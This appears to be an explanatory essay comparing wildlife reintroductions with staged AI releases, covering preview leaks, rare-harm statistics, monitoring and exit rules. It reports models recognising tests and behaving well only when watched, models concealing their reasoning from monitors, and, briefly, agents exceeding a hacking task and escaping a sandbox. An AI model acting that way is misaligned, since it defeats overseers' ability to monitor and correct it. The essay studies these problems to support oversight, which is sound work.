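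Season had a much clearer effect on the squirrels. On average, they settled about 364 meters from the release site in winter and 1,752 meters from it in fall. Residents chased off at least 20 of the newcomers, more often in fall, and five days in an enclosure could do little to prevent this.

Cheetahs in Namibia had a similar problem with humans. Weise, Lemeris and colleagues (2015), in *Cheetahs (Acinonyx jubatus) running the gauntlet*, followed 23 adults, ten of which had spent between one and 38 weeks in pens before release. The pens did not keep the cheetahs nearby after release. Many roamed over more than 4,000 square kilometers in six months, and people caused half of the deaths. Nine of the ten penned cheetahs were at least partly used to humans, compared with none of the 13 released directly. The researchers found that this habituation affected survival, so it is hard to separate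 the effect of the pen from that of long captivity.

A pen may not be worth the money even when it works. On Dirk Hartog Island, the team also released nine dibblers straight from nest boxes, which it left in place. Cameras recorded dibblers at every box, on average 237 days after release, compared with 165 days at the pens. Cowen and colleagues concluded that the pens took more time and resources without making the animals easier to monitor. They did not compare survival, so the pens could still have had a benefit that the cameras did not detect.

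A pen is most likely to help when the main danger is the animal's confusion in the first days after a move. It helps much less when the danger comes from resident animals, predators or people who will still be there when the pen opens. A developer planning a preview could likewise start by identifying the danger and asking whether a few weeks of restricted access would reduce it.

### Three kinds of release that AI developers run together

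"Staged release" in AI covers three practices that conservationists can distinguish. A soft release helps the animals cope with their new surroundings. A trial release is used to answer a question. Repeated releases build up the population and spread the risk of a bad year across several attempts.

The Dirk Hartog project has used all three. Its release of 24 hare-wallabies in 2017 was both a trial and a hard release, meant to refine how the team transported, released and monitored the animals. The boat journey took about five hours in rough seas. The rufous hare-wallaby, one of the species released, lost an average of 13% of its body weight between capture and arrival, and one animal died, probably from the stress of capture and handling. The trial was useful because these problems led the team to change its method. The next year it moved 140 hare-wallabies by helicopter in under half an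 hour, and the average weight loss for the rufous species fell to 3%.

The dibblers show the other two practices. The team used pens for a soft release, and it released animals yearly because Perth Zoo could breed only so many. It released 26 in 2019, then 31, 36 and 44, and would gladly have released more at the start. Conservationists can also combine the practices. For example, the first nine pens were also a trial of whether pens worked.

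Conservationists don't always use terms consistently either. *Social Group Membership With Residents Mediates Reinforcement Outcomes for a Translocated Bird* describes a pilot that released 16 captive-bred bush stone-curlews in "staged releases" over several months, then added 19 more. The team took one bird back into captivity after a day because it was moving erratically, then released it again with the second group. A developer could similarly withdraw a hosted model that behaved strangely in its first week and release it again later.

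Soft releases, repeated releases and trials need to be distinguished because they can fail in different ways. A soft release fails if the animals would have done better without it, and repeated releases fail if the population does not grow. A trial succeeds if the team learns from the result and acts on it, which can happen even when several animals die and may not happen when they all live. When an AI company reports that its staged release "went well", it could mean that customers liked the model, that nobody misused it, or that the company found a serious fault in time, and only the last is a good result for a trial.

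### What a limited AI preview resembles

A limited preview has little in common with a soft release, which gives animals time to recover from the journey and learn where to shelter. The model's weights stay the same throughout the preview unless the developer retrains it. During the preview, the developer may improve the safeguards around the model, and outsiders may get time to prepare.

Adding more customers is only superficially similar to repeated releases of animals. Conservationists add animals because a small population might die out. A model does not depend on other copies to keep working, and the developer can run as many copies as it has computers for.

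This leaves the trial release, which is the closest match. IUCN says the release must be reversible and the team must already have met all the formal requirements for a translocation. The team must also monitor the results properly and use them to improve later releases.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol met part of this standard, since the company had a question to answer and could have switched the model off. But OpenAI had already promised general availability, so it is unclear what the company would have done if the answer had been bad. Project Glasswing was only partly a trial, because it was also meant to give defenders a head start.

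The squirrel study suggests another kind of trial, one on a substitute. Morandini and Koprowski wanted to learn about the Mount Graham red squirrel, an endangered subspecies that was down to 35 animals after a wildfire in 2017. To avoid experimenting on those, they used a close relative from a healthy population. Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing models like Mythos followed a similar logic.

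A substitute is informative only if it responds as the original would. The two squirrels are genetically similar and live in similar forests. A weaker AI model may be a poor substitute for a stronger one, because skilled criminals have less reason to attack its safeguards. Testing a safeguard on the weaker model can show how often it blocks harmless requests, but probably not how well it will withstand determined attackers.

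### Keeping the model in the pen

The clearest effect of a soft release is that animals stay near the site, which resembles the containment a developer wants from a preview. But when soft release works, the animals stay nearby even after the pen is gone, because they have become attached to the place. A preview creates no such attachment, so the model can reach everyone as soon as the developer stops limiting access.

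Animals sometimes escape from acclimation cages early. *Post‐translocation dynamics of black‐tailed prairie dogs (Cynomys ludovicianus)* describes camera footage of several prairie dogs that burrowed out of theirs within hours of release. They kept coming back, apparently because the cages gave them food and refuge, so the escapes did little harm. People who get into an AI preview without permission, however, have no reason to give up their access.

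This may have happened to Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though not for hacking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). The statement did not confirm that the access had occurred.

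In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed David Lindner, the chief information security officer of a software security company, who was not surprised by the leak. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and said that a leak became more likely as Anthropic added more. He also thought that China must already have gained access, because a random online group had apparently done so easily. The group's easy access is a reason for concern, but it is not evidence that China got in.

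A hypothetical leak rate of 1 in 2,000 illustrates his point about numbers. If each person with access independently had that chance of letting an outsider in, whether by carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 100 people, 63% with 2,000 and 92% with 5,000. A developer that widens its preview to learn more therefore weakens the containment that justified the preview.

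Vetted users also tend to get the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did with Mythos 5. In reintroduction terms, this is like keeping the most aggressive animals in the pen and releasing the tame ones. An outsider who gets into a restricted preview could therefore have a more dangerous tool than one who waits for the public release.

Because the developer hosts the model, it can cut off an intruder it has noticed, but noticing may take a while. If Bloomberg's account is right, the forum group had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when the report appeared. A developer should probably plan for a few strangers getting into a preview, and check its records for them from the first day. If even a short leak would be unacceptable, the preview is too dangerous to run with thousands of people, however carefully the developer chose their employers.

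### A pen without predators

Conservation teams try to keep predators out of their pens. DeGregorio and colleagues put netting over one pen after a bird apparently took one of the first lizards, and the dibbler team did the same after butcherbirds began visiting. This protects the animals, but it also means that surviving in the pen is no evidence that they can survive outside. A snake seems to have killed one of the two soft-released adult lizards that died in Oklahoma, and a bird probably killed the other.

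An AI preview for vetted organizations has the same weakness. If a developer selects users for being trustworthy and then sees no misuse, that is mainly evidence that its selection worked.

Long captivity had made many of the cheetahs used to people, in a country where people were the main cause of death. Similarly, a developer that adjusts its safeguards to preview traffic also risks fitting them to the wrong users. A request to attack a server is probably legitimate when it comes from a bank's own security team, but a filter adjusted to allow it could be far too relaxed for the public. The developer would have to adjust the filter again, using data from ordinary accounts.

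Developers can pay people to attack the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. This resembles training an animal to avoid a predator before release, but it is much easier to repeat because a failed test does not destroy the model. However, hired testers work for a limited time and usually know they are in a test, while criminals can share their discoveries, return with new methods and keep trying as long as it is profitable.

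Conservationists have 17 studies that compare soft and hard release directly, but no developer seems to have published a similar comparison for AI. A developer could run one without much difficulty using a modest upgrade to a public model. It could give the new version, with all its safeguards on, to 1,000 vetted users and 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary account holders, then compare the problems each group revealed in a month. If the vetted group revealed fewer, the developer would know roughly how much its previews had been missing. It could not do this with a model capable of serious attacks, because the 1,000 ordinary account holders might include someone who wanted to carry one out.

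## How large should each step be, and what can monitoring detect?

A reintroduction gains little from each extra animal after the first few dozen. An AI preview needs far more participants, because developers use it to look for rare harms. A month-long preview with 50 organizations could easily miss a harm that would happen ten times a day after full release.

### How many animals to release

In the data Morris and colleagues collected, a project's chance of success rose steeply with the number of animals released, up to about 20 to 50, and then leveled off. It may have fallen slightly above a few hundred, but few projects released that many.

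A simple model produces a curve of roughly this shape. Suppose each founder starts a family line, each line has the same probability q of dying out, and the lines don't affect one another. All N lines die out with probability q^N, so the population survives with probability

1 − q^N

If q is 0.9, a single founder has a 10% chance of starting a lasting population, 20 founders have an 88% chance, and 50 have a 99.5% chance. Going from 20 founders to 50 adds almost 12 percentage points, but going from 50 to 100 adds only half a point.

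The model is too optimistic about large releases, because real success rates level off well below 100%. Animals at one site share the same weather, predators and diseases, so their lines tend to die out together. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the site cannot support the species at all, perhaps because foxes still live there. Then 50 founders and 500 founders both have about a 75% chance of success. Splitting the 50 between two sites, each with an independent 25% chance of being unsuitable, gives a 91% chance that at least one population survives. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that success rates plateau because introduced predators or poor habitat can make even a large release fail.

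They do not recommend 20 to 50 as the best number, because the best number depends on how the species breeds and how many animals the habitat can support. Some animals die before they breed, so the number of effective founders can be much lower than the number released. IUCN suggests using population models to plan the first release, then monitoring results to set the number and size of later ones.

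Projects that spread their releases over a longer period were also more likely to count as successes. Of the 48 populations that shrank, 38 came from projects that lasted two years or less. Repeated releases can make up for a bad year, but managers may have ended some of the short projects early because the animals were dying.

### What a preview can reveal

An AI developer needs many copies of its model in use to detect rare harms, not to ensure that enough copies survive.

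Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, independently each time. The chance that n conversations pass without it is (1 − p)^n. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the harm once, the developer needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So the developer needs

n ≈ 3/p

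By the rule of three, if n conversations produce no harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below 3/n.

Suppose 50 organizations join a preview and each has 1,000 conversations a day with the model, for a total of 1.5 million in 30 days. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 14% chance of appearing in that time. For a 95% chance, the developer would need 30 million conversations, which would take 600 days. If the public version then handles 100 million conversations a day, the harm will happen about ten times a day.

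OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days and had about 20 partners. At the same invented rate of 1,000 conversations per partner per day, it would have produced 260,000 conversations. That many would reliably reveal a harm that occurs once in 87,000 conversations, but not a much rarer one.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if vetted users were a random sample of the public. If a harm happens only when a fraudster uses the model, and no fraudster got through the vetting, a 600-day preview would reveal no more about that harm than a 30-day one.

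Many conversations are also similar to each other. A bank's security team may ask for variations on the same task a thousand times, and the developer learns much less from these than from conversations with a thousand unrelated users. Monitoring can also miss harm. If it catches only half of the cases, the developer needs twice as many conversations, and the 600 days become 1,200.

### Choosing the size of the next step

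The rule of three also helps a developer decide how fast to widen access. After a step of n conversations with no observed harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/n. If the next step has k times as many conversations, the developer should be prepared for as many as 3k cases.

| Conversations a day | Conversations in 30 days | Rarest harm with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
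| 50,000 | 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 500,000 | 15 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 5 million | 150 million | 1 in 50 million |
| 100 million | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the developer finds no cases in the 50-organization preview and goes straight to 100 million conversations a day. That is 2,000 times the preview's volume, so there could be up to 6,000 cases in the first month, or 200 a day. Going to 500,000 conversations a day instead would risk up to 30 cases in the month, or one a day.

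The number of people hurt depends on how quickly the developer notices and reacts. If that takes two weeks, the direct jump could cause 2,800 cases, compared with 14 for the smaller step. If it takes an hour, the direct jump could cause about eight. A developer with fast, reliable monitoring can therefore take larger steps, but one that learns about harms from newspapers should take very small ones.

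Smaller steps delay the full release. Going through every row of the table would take three months, which is a long time to withhold a useful product and possibly longer than a competitor would wait. The delay is easiest to justify for harms that are serious but tolerable in small numbers, such as a successful fraud. For minor harms, the developer could probably skip most of the steps. For a harm that nobody could accept even once, such as help with a working biological weapon, no incident-free preview is long enough, so the developer has to rely on safeguards and on deliberate attempts to cause the harm in testing.

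### What conservationists monitor

IUCN wants the intensity and length of monitoring to match the size of the release, the uncertainty and the risk. It describes several kinds.

Demographic monitoring tracks population size. A simple count may be enough, but teams can predict the population's future much more precisely if they also estimate survival, breeding and dispersal. They have to allow for animals they fail to see and should avoid counting animals that have moved away as dead.

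Behavioral monitoring can give early warning, for example if animals are feeding badly or failing to form groups. It is useful only if the team can compare the animals with a wild population or with the same individuals before capture.

Ecological monitoring tracks how a released population affects its surroundings. IUCN thinks it very unlikely that a population could reach its intended size without evident effects, so a team that reports a thriving population and no ecological effects has probably not looked hard enough.

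Health monitoring is meant to establish why animals die, but recapturing sick ones to examine them may make them worse. Social monitoring tracks costs, benefits and attitudes among local people, who may become more supportive if they take part. Some projects also track genetic diversity. Tissue samples from the early releases are cheap to store, and researchers can use them years later to answer new questions.

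Monitoring is much more useful with a baseline. Teams usually have less money for surveys before the release than afterward, so IUCN advises them to concentrate on the species and ecological functions that the release is most likely to affect. It also advises them to use methods that allow direct comparison with later surveys.

In practice, monitoring often goes badly. *Conservation translocations* (Berger-Tal, Blumstein and Swaisgood, 2020) reviewed 293 animal case studies from IUCN's series, which described more than 1,200 difficulties. Animal behavior caused the most trouble, followed by monitoring. Missing baseline knowledge was also a common complaint. Part of the problem is technical. Metcalf, Ewen and colleagues write that the field has traditionally lacked effective techniques for following animals after release.

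Sawyer and Conway (2025), in *Survival of captive-raised light-footed Ridgway's rails is influenced by release date*, report that many programs fail to monitor released animals. That fits the many missing survival outcomes in Skikne and colleagues' bird database. Some reviewers also judge projects after a year or less, which is far too soon for a case like the British red kite. Lee and colleagues note that many past translocations failed for reasons nobody could explain at the time, as one would expect if monitoring was rare.

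### When monitoring never ends

Monitoring of the California condor turned into permanent care. Biologists captured the last wild condor in 1987, when only 27 birds were left in the world. They bred the birds in captivity and began releasing the offspring in 1992. Hundreds now live in the wild, and Morris and colleagues count the condor among conservation's most celebrated successes.

But condors eat dead animals, and hunters' bullets leave fragments of lead in carcasses. Lead poisoning has been the most common known cause of death among the released birds. Field teams regularly trap condors, test their blood and treat the poisoned ones with drugs that bind the lead. California has required hunters to use lead-free ammunition since July 2019, but not every hunter complies. Condors also live in Arizona and Utah, which rely largely on voluntary programs.

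The condor count therefore reflects the quality of both the veterinary care and the habitat. Managers sometimes suspend a form of support to find out whether a population still needs it, but doing that here would kill birds. The underlying problem is that managers released condors before anyone had removed the threat. They may still have been right to do so, since the alternative was to keep the whole species in captivity.

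A low rate of misuse for a hosted AI model can depend on care in the same way. Classifiers block attacks, and staff investigate and close suspicious accounts. If a developer cuts its monitoring team after a year with little misuse, misuse may rise because the team had been preventing it. Developers should budget for monitoring for as long as the model is available, not just for the preview.

### Monitoring a released model

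The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes AI monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor might detect a mistake or an unauthorized action, then trigger an automatic safeguard or ask a human to review it. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another, checking its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. The institute cautions that many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

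The table below suggests AI counterparts for the main kinds of wildlife monitoring. These are inferences and have no published source.

| In a reintroduction | In an AI release | Possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, breeding and spread | Numbers of users, kinds of task, tools that users connect | The same figures for the previous model |
| Behavior | Broken instructions, attempts to exceed permissions | The previous model's behavior on similar requests |
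| Disease and causes of death | Misuse signals, near misses, confirmed incidents | Rates for the previous model |
| Effects on other species | Fraud, attacks on software, other harm to people who don't use the model | Public statistics from before the release |
| Attitudes of local people | Complaints and surveys among affected groups | A survey before the release |
| Stored tissue samples | Stored usage records, within privacy limits | Records from the first day |

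Near misses are probably the most useful signal in a small preview, because they are more common than harms. Suppose that for every serious harm there are 1,000 near misses, such as attacks that a safeguard stopped at the last step. If the harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, near misses occur once in 10,000. The developer would need 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near miss, which the 50-organization preview would produce in less than a day. The dibbler team on Dirk Hartog Island similarly weighed its animals to detect problems before they died.

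Nobody knows the true ratio of near misses to harms, and it may change. A new kind of attack might succeed the first time and produce no near misses. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers measure the process as well as the outcome, for example by counting how often an agent violates its constraints and checking how complete its activity records are. It still lists monitoring for rare events as an open problem.

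Effects on society are harder to detect because they build up slowly and have many causes. If complaints about fraudulent email rise by 8% in the month after a release, the cause may be the model, a holiday season or a competitor's product. In a staged release, the developer could check by opening access in some countries a month before others and comparing the change in complaints between the two groups. The comparison would be blurred, since a criminal in one country can write to victims in another, but it would still be better than comparing one month with the next. After a simultaneous worldwide launch, the developer can no longer compare countries this way.

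### When to widen access and when to go back

Some software engineers already write their release criteria in advance. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a validation gate, which accepts or rejects a system after testing a sample of its behavior. The engineers choose what to measure and set a threshold for each measure. A gate is statistically sound at level δ if the probability that it accepts an unacceptable system is at most δ.

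Suppose the developer will tolerate a harm at most once in 10 million conversations and sets δ at 5%. By the rule of three, a gate that requires zero cases then needs 30 million conversations. If the developer wants to widen access after 1.5 million, it has to accept a higher rate of harm, accept a greater chance of error or rely on another kind of evidence, and it should state which.

Alenezi also points out that an unchanged system can pass a gate and later become unacceptable because the world around it has changed. For example, a safe model may stop being safe once someone publishes instructions for misusing it. The developer therefore has to keep repeating the check after the full release.

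Some experimental evidence supports releasing AI systems through a series of gates, although it comes from simulated robots. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for upgrading a robot arm's skills. Each new version first had to pass compatibility checks and tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It then ran in shadow, receiving the same inputs as the old version while the old version stayed in control. It could take over only after this, under monitoring, and the system could return to the old version if something went wrong.

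Replacing the old version immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the sixth and last round of upgrades, 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged procedure had a slightly lower success rate, 67.4%, and no unsafe activations. Running the new version in shadow revealed 40% of the faults that sandbox tests had missed. Even in simulation, going back to the old version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where behavior drifted after activation.

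The researchers found no unsafe activations, but they ran only six rounds with each of 15 random seeds (different random starting points). If each round counts as one trial per seed, that makes 90 trials, and the true rate of unsafe activations could still be as high as about 3%. Shadow running still looks worth copying. An AI developer could send a sample of real requests to both the current model and the new one, show users only the current model's answers, and compare the two sets of answers. This would test the new model on far more varied requests than a preview for 50 organizations would. It would not show how people respond to the new model's answers, and the developer would have to simulate any tools so that the shadow model could not, for example, send a real email.

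A developer could combine these ideas into a short list of rules and publish it before the preview. For example (the numbers are invented):

- Widen access tenfold after 15 million conversations with no confirmed serious harm.
- Hold access where it is if near misses run at twice the previous model's rate for three days.
- Return automatically to the previous step after a confirmed serious harm, or if the monitoring system stops working for more than an hour.

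Automatic rules are valuable because a company that has announced a launch date will find reasons to explain away a bad result. But false alarms can trigger them. If a daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. Lowering the daily chance to 0.1% reduces this to 3%, but the check will then miss some real problems. A competitor or a prankster could also set off the alarm on purpose. It seems sensible to pause the expansion on weak signals, since a pause does little harm, and to reserve automatic withdrawal for strong ones.

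The AI Security Institute recently had to apply such rules to itself. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, the institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Outsiders could compare its promises with what it said it had done. None of the AI company previews in 2026 gave them that much to check. But the institute set its conditions after the incident, whereas a conservation team would have set them before the release.

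### Models that recognize tests

AI models can increasingly work out what their testers want to see, which wild animals don't try to do, even if they behave differently in a pen. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes or suspects it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

Test conversations are weaker evidence about rare harms if the model can recognize them as tests. Suppose a developer runs 30 million test conversations, and the model recognizes nine in ten of them and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 3 million are evidence of its ordinary behavior, so the lowest rate of harm the developer can rule out is ten times higher than it thought. Those 3 million may also include few tests of the most dangerous behavior, since such tests could be the easiest to recognize.

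The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the problem is now widespread in its pre-release tests. In one set of tests, a model considered the possibility that it was being evaluated in nearly every case. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. A monitor that reads the reasoning will therefore see less of what matters. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

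A model that mentions it might be in a test could still act exactly as it would have otherwise, or it could behave well in tests and misbehave outside them. A developer that sees only good behavior in tests can't tell which kind of model it has.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI auditing agents to search for misbehavior.

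Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for a limited release, because real users send real requests and connect real tools. A developer can learn things from a few weeks of such use that no number of artificial tests could show. The developer should try to make the preview resemble ordinary use, though, because the model may treat the whole preview as another test if its instructions mention a preview or its users mostly try to trick it.

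### Measuring a step in capability

So far, the size of a step has meant the number of people or conversations a model reaches. A step can also be large because the new model is much more capable than the last one. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure that increase in capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, began the exchange on 22 November by proposing a measure called perplexity. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word fragment in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always assigned equal probability to three fragments, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 3. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

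In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that developers would use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI calculates it on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to about 2.1, so a small change in the number can accompany a large change in what models can do.

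On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a proposal for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

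OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make it work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Without a number, the limit cannot stop anyone. Downes (2026), in a short commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI published figures that help its competitors and, by its own account, stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September after an agent had escaped from a sandbox.

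Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes models capable and developers could easily game it.

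Kaplan's main concern was reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 in Kaplan's figures, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If developers agreed to limit only pretraining loss, they would have a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

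Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress in capability would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly, particularly because developers under such a limit would put all their effort into methods that improve capability without lowering perplexity.

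The two companies' scores are not comparable either, because each measures loss on its own private code. This is probably the easier problem to fix. An outside body could test every developer's models on the same secret collection of text. It would have to measure loss per character instead of per word fragment, because developers divide words differently. Kaplan also raised the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's posts had mentioned.

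Perplexity could serve as an early warning, though Kaplan is right that it would be a poor limit on its own. A developer knows the loss before later training, so an unusually large drop could trigger more testing and a smaller first release. The decision to widen access should rest on tests of the finished model with its tools connected, because that is what people will use. However, evaluation awareness makes those tests less reliable, whereas a model has little opportunity to manipulate its pretraining loss.

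OpenAI's condition for the first limit may prove stricter than intended. It requires that people can still monitor the models, and the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that newer models are harder to monitor. If that trend continues, a developer that took the condition seriously might have to stop well before reaching any agreed level of perplexity.

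## Can a release be stopped or undone?

A conservation team can stop releasing animals whenever it likes. Recapturing those already released is much harder, and may become impossible before anyone sees a reason to do it. An AI developer can switch off a hosted model at any time, but by then people may depend on it. If the developer has published the weights, it can't get them back.

### What an exit strategy contains

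IUCN says the exit strategy should list the signs of failure and how long the team will tolerate each one, so that the team can leave in an orderly way and defend its decision. Unacceptable effects can also end a project, even if the animals are thriving.

The time limit matters as much as the sign of failure. Many healthy projects have no surviving young in their first year, so a team needs a rule such as "no surviving young after five litters". Suppose that in a healthy project, half of all litters include at least one pup that survives its first year. If litters succeed or fail independently, the chance that the first five all fail is 0.5^5, so the rule would wrongly end about one healthy project in 32. But one outbreak of disease could kill five litters in the same summer, so the rule should also require the failures to span several years.

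Planners also have to decide before the release whether removing the animals would be acceptable. Trapping can make animals suffer, and local people may have grown fond of them or may object to the methods. IUCN's rule about addressing local people's concerns also covers removals during an exit. Managers might not have to kill the animals, since they might be able to move the survivors elsewhere or keep the population small enough to limit the damage. If the species has become a pest, though, repairing the damage may cost far more than the project has, and funders may be less willing to support the next project.

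### How long the window stays open

Removing a whole population may be possible only very early, when, as IUCN warns, the harm "may not yet be evident".

A simple formula gives the time available. Suppose the population starts with N₀ animals and grows exponentially at rate r, so that it has N₀e^(rt) animals after time t. People notice the harm when the population reaches size D, and managers can remove every animal only while there are no more than R. The population reaches D at time ln(D/N₀)/r and R at time ln(R/N₀)/r. The time to act is the difference:

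T = ln(R/D)/r

Releasing fewer animals delays the harm but does not give managers more time to respond once they notice it.

If the population doubles every year, r is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. Suppose managers can remove up to 1,000 animals. If people notice the harm when there are 250 animals, managers have two years to act. If they notice it at 4,000, the result is minus two years, because the population grew too large to remove two years earlier.

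For a hosted model, R needs a different meaning, because the developer can switch the model off however many people use it. R could sensibly be the number of users the developer could move back to the previous model using computers reserved for that purpose. Suppose that number is 1 million, and that users of the new model double every week. A developer that notices a harm at 250,000 users has two weeks to act before it can no longer move everyone back. If it notices the harm at 4 million users, it is two weeks too late, and switching off the new model would leave some users without service.

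If investigating and acting takes time a, the team has to notice the harm before the population reaches Re^(−ra). Wildlife managers who need 18 months for hearings and trapping would have to notice it before there are about 354 animals. A developer that needs three weeks would have to notice it before there are 125,000 users.

Better monitoring adds little time when a product grows fast. Halving D adds one doubling time to the window, which is a year for the animals but only a week for the developer. Slowing growth helps more. If users doubled every month instead of every week, the developer's two weeks would become two months. The developer could also cap the number of users below R until it had better evidence, which wildlife managers can rarely do with a population. The window would stay open for as long as the cap held.

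The formula leaves out the slow early growth of many released populations and the crowding that eventually limits them. It also assumes that harm becomes visible at a certain population size, but some harms appear only after a certain time. If 20 animals doubled every year and the harm took ten years to appear, there would be about 20,000 animals by then.

### A clean exit in the Great Smoky Mountains

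The red wolf once lived across much of the southeastern United States, but by 1980 it was extinct in the wild. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which was in charge of its recovery, wanted at least three self-sustaining wild populations totaling at least 220 animals. One of the sites it tried was Great Smoky Mountains National Park, on the North Carolina-Tennessee border.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Notice of Termination of the Red Wolf Reintroduction Project* (1998) describes what went wrong when the Service released red wolves in a park. In late 1991 it released one family group as an experiment, to see how the wolves would interact with people, livestock and coyotes. The first signs were good, and it released 37 more wolves between late 1992 and 1996. Wolves had 30 pups in the wild, in seven litters. Only two of the pups are known to have survived, and staff had taken both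 out of the wild at six months. Staff found parvovirus, parasites and malnutrition, and coyotes killed at least one pup. Of the 37 wolves, 26 left the park and either died or had to be caught, probably because its steep forests held too little prey.

It was reasonable to test whether wolves attacked livestock, and watching one family could show that. But the trial could hardly show whether pups would survive year after year, so it did not settle whether the project would work.

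The Service announced the end of the project in October 1998. It was then tracking two adults and two pups in the wild. It planned to catch them by the end of the year and move them to captive breeding facilities. It had lost contact with another 32 animals, mostly pups too small to wear radio collars, and presumed them dead. WBIR, a television station in Tennessee, reports that staff recaptured all but one of the wolves released with collars.

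The withdrawal was unusually clean, mainly because the population had never grown, but it could probably have come sooner. Pups were already dying in the summer of 1993, yet the Service kept releasing wolves for three more years and took another two to end the project. Its notice does not mention any limit set in advance. By the end, there had been seven litters and no pup had lived a year in the wild, so a rule to stop after five failed litters would have ended the project earlier.

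The Service also took steps after the exit that are worth copying. It kept the legal rules for the park's wolves in force in case any of the missing animals were alive, and planned to drop the rules only once those wolves would have died of old age. It asked the public to report any wolf-like animal with a radio collar. Park managers used what they had learned about public support when they returned elk to the park in 2001.

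The legal basis for catching the last four wolves was more awkward. The rules let staff move an animal for genetic reasons, remove one that threatened people or property, or help one that was sick, injured or orphaned. The Service justified taking the male because he was associating with a coyote, and the female because she might do the same and was already visiting campgrounds. It then justified taking the pups because removing both parents would orphan them, which is a little circular. A rule that allowed removal at the end of the project would have been easier to defend.

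### A legal status that allows for failure

These rules came from section 10(j) of the Endangered Species Act, which Congress added in 1982. It lets federal agencies release a protected species outside its current range as an "experimental population" if the release helps conserve the species and the new population is geographically separate from existing ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Experimental Populations Under the Endangered Species Act* (2023) counts more than 60 such populations, including gray wolves, California condors and a river snail.

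The law generally treats an experimental population as threatened, even if the species as a whole is endangered. This lets the agency write special rules for it, including when people may remove or kill an animal. A rancher may be more willing to accept wolves nearby if the rules let him shoot one that is killing his sheep.

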